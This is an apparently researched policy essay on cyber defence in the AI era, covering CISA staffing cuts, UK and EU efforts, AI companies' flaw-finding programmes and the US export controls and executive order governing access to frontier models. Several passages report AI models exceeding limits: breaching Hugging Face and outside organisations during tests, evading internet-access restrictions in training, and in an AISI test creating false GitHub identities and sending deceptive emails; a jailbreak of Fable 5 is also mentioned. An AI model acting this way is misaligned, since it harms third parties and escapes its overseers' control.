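Changes of leadership have made this harder. CISA had no permanent director when LoSapio appeared before the Senate, and the previous nominee had withdrawn earlier that year. In November the president removed Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director, the official who coordinates policy from the White House, and nominated the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, to replace him. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he "didn't think that person was good enough".

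### The administration's answer

The White House budget justifies the cuts by accusing CISA of poor management and of censoring Americans through its work on misinformation. It promises to return the agency to defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. Representative Mark Amodei, who chairs the House subcommittee that wrote the spending bill, made a milder case in *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*. He argued that CISA had strayed from the authority Congress gave it and that the bill removed duplicated contracts and jobs while still investing in cyber defence.

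LoSapio told senators that he did not "necessarily believe more money means more security". That is true in general, and Axios reports that some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. But Axios does not name them, and the administration has not published an evaluation showing which programmes failed. These doubts justify an audit of CISA, but they are a poor reason to offer buyouts across the agency, because employees choose whether to leave and the most skilled can usually find other work most easily.

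The administration has also changed course on staffing. In March 2026, Andersen planned to hire about 300 people for the most important jobs. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance. On 25 November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented a wider programme. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected over 400 more in the coming months and was now exempt from the usual hiring limits.

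This hiring reverses only part of the cuts. The administration seems to have cut CISA below its own target and to be hiring back up to it. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that CISA probably needed about 2,800 people, some 600 more than it then had. The 200 recruits and the 400 still to come would fill that gap, and the fiscal 2027 request would fund 2,865 positions. If everyone arrives and nobody else leaves, CISA will still have about 500 fewer people than at the start of 2025.

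Recruitment may be slow. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, thinks the government's treatment of its employees will put candidates off. New recruits also cannot quickly replace people who knew whom to call at each utility. An industry source told Axios that companies were no longer sure who at CISA to share threat information with.

CISA is only one part of the federal effort. In March 2026 the administration published a national cyber strategy whose aims include protecting critical infrastructure, but a strategy does not itself provide funding. The November programme includes more practical steps. According to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, CI Fortify helps infrastructure operators keep essential services running during a major disruption, and Gold Eagle, which began in July, coordinates the search for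 software flaws and gives more private companies access to advanced models. Federal agencies must now fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. Another scheme, the US Tech Force, has hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers to modernise and secure government systems.

The government has also acted against fraud. Kash Patel, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), said a campaign against scam centres had seized nearly $17 billion and prevented more than $690 million in losses. The second figure deserves caution because it is an estimate of crimes that did not happen, made by the agency that takes credit for preventing them. Still, the government would not be doing all this if it had simply lost interest in defence.

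### Britain and the European Union

Britain has spent more deliberately on understanding the AI threat, giving AISI about £66 million a year. However, AISI's measurements do not fix weaknesses in public computer systems, such as those in hospitals. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported significant gaps in the cyber defences of 58 critical government systems. One in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. A year later the government announced a plan to strengthen its own defences, backed by more than £210 million.

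In October 2026 the UK's AI minister warned that defences would likely be breached. The warning strengthens the case for spending on recovery as well as prevention, so that a hospital can restore its records and keep treating patients after a successful attack. It does not prove that Britain spends too little, since no affordable defence stops every attack.

The European Union relies more on law. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a budget of less than €30 million a year. That is about a hundredth of CISA's, but the comparison is misleading because national governments do most of the operational work. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA a further €36 million over three years to run a reserve of private incident responders that governments can call on during a major attack.

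The EU's incident-reporting duties are stronger on paper than those of the United States, which is still completing its own. Under the NIS2 directive, operators in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. But the ability to enforce these duties is uneven, because member states have to write the directive into national law, and in May 2025 the Commission formally reprimanded 19 of the 27 for failing to do so fully.

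In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI-enabled cyber threats. Any of these governments that left its defences unchanged afterwards did so knowing the danger.

### Biological defence

Biological defence is a useful second test because CISA's political history has little to do with it. If the United States had also neglected biological defence, hostility to CISA could not be the whole explanation.

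The cheapest protection is to make DNA manufacturers screen their customers as well as their orders. A 2024 federal framework did this indirectly, by requiring researchers with federal money to buy from companies that screen. Such a rule does not cover buyers without federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with more attention to whether screening could be verified. In July the administration's AI Action Plan endorsed the same basic requirement for federally funded institutions, but the deadline passed in August without a new version of the framework.

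The delay looks more like weak follow-through than opposition to screening. Other governments have not solved the problem either. Britain's screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law, but they cannot bind manufacturers until legislators adopt the law.

The record on vaccines is more contentious. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and promised to fund other types. In May his department had already announced a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses.

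The two sums are similar, so total spending may have changed little, but the money bought a different capability. Developers can design an mRNA vaccine soon after they learn a pathogen's genetic sequence, without first growing the pathogen. That speed matters most against a new or engineered disease, for which Feldman and Feldman want rapid design and manufacture. On this point the charge is persuasive even if the total budget didn't fall.

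Biological detection has suffered from a dispute over which agency should run it. For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed to move the work of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office into CISA, including the national centre that watches for biological threats, and to cut about $40 million. Congress's fiscal 2026 act gave some of that work, an $84 million biological support programme, to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House plan would have CISA take on biological work while it was still replacing a third of its cyber staff. The request would still fund the national laboratory for biodefence analysis.

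### Neglect, politics or a preference for industry

The case that governments have given defence too low a priority is strongest on US staffing. CISA lost about a third of its staff while AI models were rapidly getting better at attacking networks, and the administration's later hiring plan implies that it had cut too far. The case is weaker on funding, because Congress refused part of the cuts and the largest cut quoted was only a request. It does not fit Britain well, where the government has added money but started from a poor position. For the United States, the charge remains a strong suspicion, and proving it would require evidence about workload or losses.

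Politics explains the cuts at CISA better than neglect does. In 2020 Trump dismissed the agency's first director, Chris Krebs, who had publicly affirmed that the presidential election was secure. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he still associates CISA with that episode, and the budget's language about censorship also suggests a political motive. Not all Republicans are hostile to CISA. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, says he strongly supports the agency's role. Neglect better explains the late screening framework and the post of chief AI officer that CISA left empty.

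Companies appear to have gained responsibility partly because the government withdrew, without anyone designing a system in which they could take over. The White House proposed to close most of the CISA division whose staff pass intelligence to companies and coordinate their work. A government that planned to let industry lead would have had good reason to keep those staff. There is still some evidence of a deliberate preference for industry. Gold Eagle gives companies a larger part in finding flaws, and LoSapio came from Palantir, a security and data company.

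## What AI companies do for defence and why they act first

While CISA was losing staff, the companies that make frontier models were starting defensive programmes. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, and OpenAI followed with Patch the Planet in June. Both use their models to find software flaws before attackers do, and offer trusted access to selected defenders. So far they have found many more flaws than anyone has fixed.

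### Project Glasswing

Anthropic trained Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and concluded that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

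Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 for every million tokens (small pieces of text) they feed into the model and $125 for every million it produces. A scan that took in 200 million tokens and produced 10 million would cost $6,250.

About 150 more organisations in 15 countries joined Project Glasswing in June, according to CyberScoop. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations* (Tarre, 2026) reported that they included providers of power, water and healthcare. In October, Anthropic merged the project into a wider scheme with three tiers of trusted access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The Defense tier covers work such as investigating break-ins, and individual researchers with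 a record of reporting flaws can apply. The Red Team tier adds authorised mock attacks and admits only organisations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and serves a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet that group together.

Glasswing's partners mostly search their own products for flaws. Between April and July they found at least 129,000 verified flaws, by Anthropic's count. That figure comes from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico also reports that Anthropic found about 5,500 more flaws itself, and that the two groups of flaws have received just over 9,300 patches in total. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws had a patch.

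Anthropic runs the search for those other flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Its models produce a list of possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw and judges how serious it is. Anthropic reports the confirmed ones to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It also sends maintainers some findings without the outside check.

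On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws, of which the outside firms had reviewed about a sixth. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched once a fix lands after the report, so many of the computers that need these fixes may still lack them.

### Daybreak and Patch the Planet

Daybreak is OpenAI's main cyber defence programme. Its Blue level gives vetted people access for general defensive work, and its Red level allows authorised attack research with more advanced models. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up, joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Within two hours, an OpenAI model found a flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely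 used operating system. The Debian Project, which maintains the faulty code, issued a patch.

OpenAI also searches software for flaws itself, using its models. It reported 948 potential flaws in Linux, the software at the core of most servers, and 81 new ones in the Firefox browser. People still have to confirm many such findings.

In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that run essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The subsidised access lasts six months, and none of the $1 billion is a cash grant to a hospital or water company, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026).

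Patch the Planet is the part of Daybreak that focuses on fixing open-source software. OpenAI runs it with the security firm Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), an engineer first asks a project's maintainers what help they want. The engineer then searches the code with OpenAI's models, checks every finding by hand before reporting it, and writes and tests fixes. The maintainers decide which fixes to accept. They also get six months of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium subscription. Early projects included the programming languages Python and Go.

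The first week of Patch the Planet produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 public reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The later totals in the table come from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

| Stage | Anthropic's open-source scan, 2 November 2026 | Patch the Planet, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 possible flaws | 2,055 issues |
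| Checked by people before reporting | 6,376, of which 6,009 proved valid | all |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Fixed in the software | 629 | 472 |
| Installed by users | not counted | not counted |

Maintainers have fixed about 23% of the issues that OpenAI's Patch the Planet reported and 12% of those that Anthropic reported. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI, because Patch the Planet works with projects that want its help and does much of the repair work for them. Even so, fixes have fallen behind reports. On 25 October Exame found 1,995 issues and 679 written patches on the same dashboard. By early November the dashboard listed 60 more issues but no more patches.

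Fixes can also cause new problems. In October Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 regressions, where a change had broken or slowed something that used to work. None weakened a security protection. This was an internal review, but the result is more believable because it doesn't flatter the firm.

A flaw in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, required much wider cooperation. The PHP Foundation had known of the underlying fault since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The foundation asked for an audit in July 2026, and within two weeks Calif, a security firm in the programme, had used an OpenAI model to show that attackers could take over a server. PHP's maintainers then spent about two months repairing the flaw.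 OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits them with leading the work, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections and Wiz found the flaws independently. Government cyber agencies also took part.

Google belongs to Glasswing and also has its own systems, Big Sleep, which searches for flaws, and CodeMender, which writes fixes. Google announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep in August 2025. In October 2025 it said that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, each reviewed by a human researcher. These are Google's own counts, and they are too old to show what its current models can do.

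### What outside checks found

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has followed Glasswing since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, a figure that Poireault (2026) publicized in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The count comes from a public ledger that Anthropic rarely updates, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low. The ledger and dashboard already disagreed in September, and Garrity (2026) could not reconcile them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

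Garrity's work on severity is more damaging to Anthropic's claims. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and a maintainer had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), similarly reports that the outside firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 flaws the model rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating about 62% of the time. Any count of serious flaws based on the model's ratings is therefore probably too high.

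The claim that 94% of reviewed findings are valid has a similar problem. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, accepted six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. That service sends findings without human review, while the 94% covers only findings that the outside firms checked. Those firms also count a real bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. For an unpaid maintainer, the curl result is the better guide to how much time the reports will waste.

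Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which VulnCheck regards as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. But the number would also be low if the defence had worked and maintainers had fixed the flaws before anyone else found them.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults, provides better evidence that the models find things worth fixing. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that an earlier Anthropic model found 22 flaws in two weeks and that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla later fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. OpenAI says that Mozilla patched a flaw found by one of its models two days before a hacking contest, and that five of the six teams planning to attack Firefox then withdrew.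 If OpenAI is right that the patch caused the withdrawals, other people had already found the same flaw.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have installed a patch would help attackers. That is a good reason for delay, but it means outsiders must wait months to check the most impressive claims.

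### Why companies act first

Companies could act before hospitals or government agencies because a developer tests a model before release and so learns what it can do before anyone else. This is why Glasswing could begin with a model the public had never used. The advantage should shrink as similar models spread. A company also needs a reason to act first, and there are at least four possible motives.

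One reason AI companies act first is that they run on the same software as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that the open-source projects it scans support much of its own infrastructure, and it promises to scan any open-source package it adopts. A company with only this motive would concentrate on widely used code and ignore the control system of a 30-year-old waterworks. This motive therefore explains the open-source scanning much better than the invitations to water and power providers.

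Another motive is to avoid legal liability and blame. If criminals used a new model to shut down a hospital, its developer would want to show that it had warned defenders and helped them prepare. A company with this motive would time its help around new releases and embarrassing incidents. OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme on the day it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. After its own models broke into the company Hugging Face, it also began to speak of a "Defender's Window", a short period for strengthening defences before attackers get equally good models. However, a company worried about attacks would also help defenders just before a release, so we can't tell from the timing whether a company is acting out of concern or self-protection.

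The wish for customers explains why the help comes mostly as access to the companies' own products. Cash made up less than 4% of Anthropic's original commitment of up to $104 million, and the rest was credit for its own model. OpenAI also subsidises access to its products. A security team that builds its work around a model for six months may well pay to keep it. Credits also probably cost the company less than their face value, since the list price normally includes a profit. But even a charitable AI company might give access to its model, because that is what it has to offer.

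Companies may also hope to forestall regulation. If so, they would present their programmes as proof that no law is needed. But Anthropic described an essential role for governments in its launch announcement and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. Companies could still support rules in general while hoping that a good record will make them milder, and the design of these programmes does not show whether they have this hope.

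Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is more revealing, because it meant giving up sales to the general public. A company that cared only about winning customers would have been less likely to do that, although the secrecy also attracted a lot of attention. OpenAI's spending is less flattering. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching for flaws in Linux and roughly $6 million on one famous problem in fluid dynamics, according to Fernholz. An OpenAI researcher says the company now devotes significant computing power to open-source security without charge.

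The companies' motives will be easier to judge when the subsidies run out, which could be around March 2027 for the first organisations in OpenAI's programme. A company looking for customers would keep the organisations that can pay, while one that wanted to limit the damage from its models, for whatever reason, would also have grounds to keep helping small water companies that can't. For now, the wish for customers best explains what companies give, and early knowledge combined with fear of blame best explains the timing.

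### The incentive to release first

Defenders benefit when a developer waits before releasing a powerful model, but the developer loses sales while it waits and may lose customers to a rival. Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy reflects this pressure. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

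There is a reasonable argument for pausing only with a significant lead. If a less careful rival is only weeks behind, a company that pauses alone delays the danger by a few weeks and loses influence over what happens next. But suppose every company adopts this condition, and three developers without adequate safeguards are within a month of one another. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three would prefer a pause that applied to everyone. The condition therefore gives the least protection when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to hurry.

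Two months after removing a promise to pause from its policy, Anthropic still held Mythos Preview back from general release. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards for such a release. In October it still gave its strongest cyber models only to vetted users.

Restraint of this kind gives defenders a head start of only the few months that open-weight models take to catch up. Almost seven months after Glasswing began, about seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch, though many of the reports were recent and some patches were no doubt on the way. The head start helps only if people use it to repair flaws, and those people do not work for the company that decides how long it lasts.

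### Selling protection against a threat one helped to create

Critics see a conflict of interest. A developer that trains a model to write and analyse code also makes it better at breaking into computers, and then offers the model to the people who need protection. The model is easier to sell if it appears more frightening. The inflated severity ratings are consistent with this suspicion, though a model could also overrate flaws because it knows too little about how each project uses its code.

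Accidents in 2026 strengthened the objection, because the threat came from the developers themselves and no criminal had to obtain a model first. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their cyber abilities. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, another OpenAI model got around limits on its internet access during training, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

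Both companies responded by pausing some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. After the September incident, it announced a much broader pause of training and testing for its most capable models. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These steps slowed the companies' own work, so they are hard to dismiss as publicity. But they came after models had entered other people's systems, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

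The companies' main justification is that dangerous capabilities would arrive anyway. Anthropic expects many developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and the progress of Chinese open-weight models supports that. If so, a company that withdrew would stop helping with defence while the threat remained. The argument is weaker for the leading companies as a group, because the models they release and the techniques others copy from them affect how soon other developers reach similar capabilities.

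The companies' supporters also argue that nobody else could have acted as fast. This is largely true of finding flaws. Researchers with an AI model took two weeks to exploit a fault that the PHP Foundation had been stuck on for two years. But the companies were fast partly because they had the only copies of the model. A public agency might have started at the same time if it had been given the model early enough and had enough staff. Speed is therefore a better reason to rely on companies in an emergency than to leave the work with them afterwards.

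A good patch protects a hospital even if the company that supplied it has a conflict of interest. But the conflict does affect how far the public should trust the company's account of the danger and of its own success, which is a reason to want checks by people whom AI developers do not pay. VulnCheck only partly meets this need, since it sells services to organisations worried about software flaws.

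### What companies cannot do alone

Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security had once depended on how quickly people could find flaws and now depended on how quickly they could verify, report and patch them. Some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly because they could not keep up. By contrast, businesses using one of Anthropic's security products patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to the businesses repairing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

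From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The deadline will apply even if the maintainer does nothing. Once a patch exists, users will have 30 days to install it before Anthropic publishes full technical details, down from 45.

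Anthropic argues that keeping flaws secret is becoming less useful because several people using AI models now find the same flaw. VulnCheck's figures support this. The ledger listed two duplicate findings in September and more than 1,650 in November. A shorter deadline may protect users from attackers who have already found the flaw. But a private company set the deadline, and it will put more pressure on maintainers who never agreed to it. Anthropic promises to negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure, where it expects patches to take more time.

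Even a finished patch may not help an old system. PHP's developers released corrected versions in October, but they will not officially fix version 8.1 or older. If a clinic's booking system works only with an old version, the clinic, rather than an AI company, has to decide whether to replace the system, pay somebody for an unofficial repair or remain exposed.

Ji and Lohn point out in CyberScoop that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. Operators of critical infrastructure also have good reasons to install updates slowly. Regressions like the 21 that Trail of Bits found would be a serious problem for a power company, so it has to test each update on spare equipment, if it has any, and then find an hour when it can safely switch off part of the system.

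Suppose a small water company accepts six months of free access to a powerful model, which finds 300 flaws in the company's systems. Its only technician can test and install five fixes a week. When the free access ends after 26 weeks, the technician has fixed 130 flaws and 170 remain. A better model would make the list longer or more accurate, and might prepare the fixes in advance, but the company would still need a second technician.

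## Who decides who may use the strongest models for defence

A small water company can use a powerful model to find 300 flaws only if somebody gives it access. Early access gives defenders a head start of only a few months before open-weight models catch up. Most flaws will stay hidden if too few organisations get the model in that time, but giving it to more of them raises the chance that one will misuse it or let an attacker steal its login.

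Suppose each recipient has a 0.2% chance of letting an attacker in during the head start, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one recipient lets an attacker in is about 10% with 50 recipients and about 33% with 200. The benefit of each new recipient usually falls as the list grows, because a company that maintains an operating system protects millions of users while a regional bank mostly protects itself. The list should end where the next recipient would add more risk than protection. Nobody knows these figures for a real model, so whoever draws up the list must rely on judgement and has some room to favour friends.

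Even a careful recipient can cause harm. In July 2026 AISI gave two models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards for a test. Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

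### Companies chose the first recipients

The partners that Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing got early access to Mythos Preview, as did the US government and AISI, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). OpenAI soon followed with a limited release of its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Others had to negotiate for access. By early June, Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access and invited verified defenders to apply. Most of the world's governments and central banks still did not have access to either model.

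Anthropic's first access list was better suited to repairing widely used software than to protecting vulnerable organisations, such as a hospital with an old booking system. Some security researchers also complained that they did not know what kind of access they had or how far they could test a model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence research institute.

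### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

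The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg published the letter four days later, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Lawfare explains that these letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule requires. The Commerce Department had regularly used them to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

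HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal provisions behind the letter. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns foreign military intelligence.

Lawfare found this kind of legal basis plausible on its face, but that basis depends on what counts as an export. When an engineer in Berlin sends Fable a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. The Harvard essay calls it unsettled whether the developer has exported anything. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which explains why the order reached Anthropic's staff.

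The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, Amazon reported the jailbreak and claimed that it gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

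Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. If Anthropic's account is accurate, officials withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people because it could do an ordinary defensive task.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted US organisations. It dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government therefore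 gained some influence over later models when it gave up its control over these two.

OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

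### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump had signed an order on early access, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before the export controls. Section 3 tells federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its new model is a "covered frontier model", let the government examine the model early, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" to use it for defence before others can.

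The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides which models the order covers. The decision is based on a classified test of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The order would therefore not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. Another firm, A&O Shearman, notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

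The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", and Roll Call (2026) reports it that way. Other news reports describe the timing differently. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes access for up to 30 days before release, while Breaking Defense (2026) reports that government agencies and trusted partners both get the model 30 days before publication.

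The difference affects how long defenders have access to a model before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order's text, the government can get access on 1 September, and the power companies have two months before the public release. On Breaking Defense's reading, the government and the power companies both get access on 1 November and have one month. The order sets no minimum or maximum for how long partners have access before the public does.

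An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR, a lobbying firm. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The administration had also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, Roll Call reports. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

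If rivals will match a model 150 days after it is ready, a 14-day government review uses up about 9% of the head start, a 30-day review 20% and a 90-day review 60%. A review can be worth the delay if officials find a serious weakness in the safeguards or use the time to repair their own systems. But after a long review, the partners could receive a model that attackers will soon have too.

The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But Commerce imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic under export law, which that disclaimer does not cover. A developer can therefore have good reason to fear the consequences of refusing, even if the framework is voluntary in law.

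The order also directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". This could help defenders whom companies would otherwise reach last.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so public knowledge of it comes from people who attended briefings.

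Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition. Several officials from different parts of government, rather than one agency, will review a model. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for employees. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit could protect against accidents with unreleased models, but it would also interrupt any search for flaws the company was running.

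Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. That makes the tests more realistic, because an early version may lack its final safeguards. But if public release follows soon after the review, the trusted partners may have hardly any time with the model before everyone else gets it. In practice, the 30 days could then match the press descriptions more closely than the text of the order.

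The framework leaves out open-weight models, although officials said that could change, according to a New York Times report by McCabe, Isaac and colleagues. A voluntary scheme could do little about the Chinese ones anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". American companies that release open-weight models worry that their customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, even though nobody has found the open ones unsafe.

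Critics with very different politics object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said in a public statement quoted by Nolan that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that the test itself may need to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. But he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that he sees no good reason to hide how the programme works.

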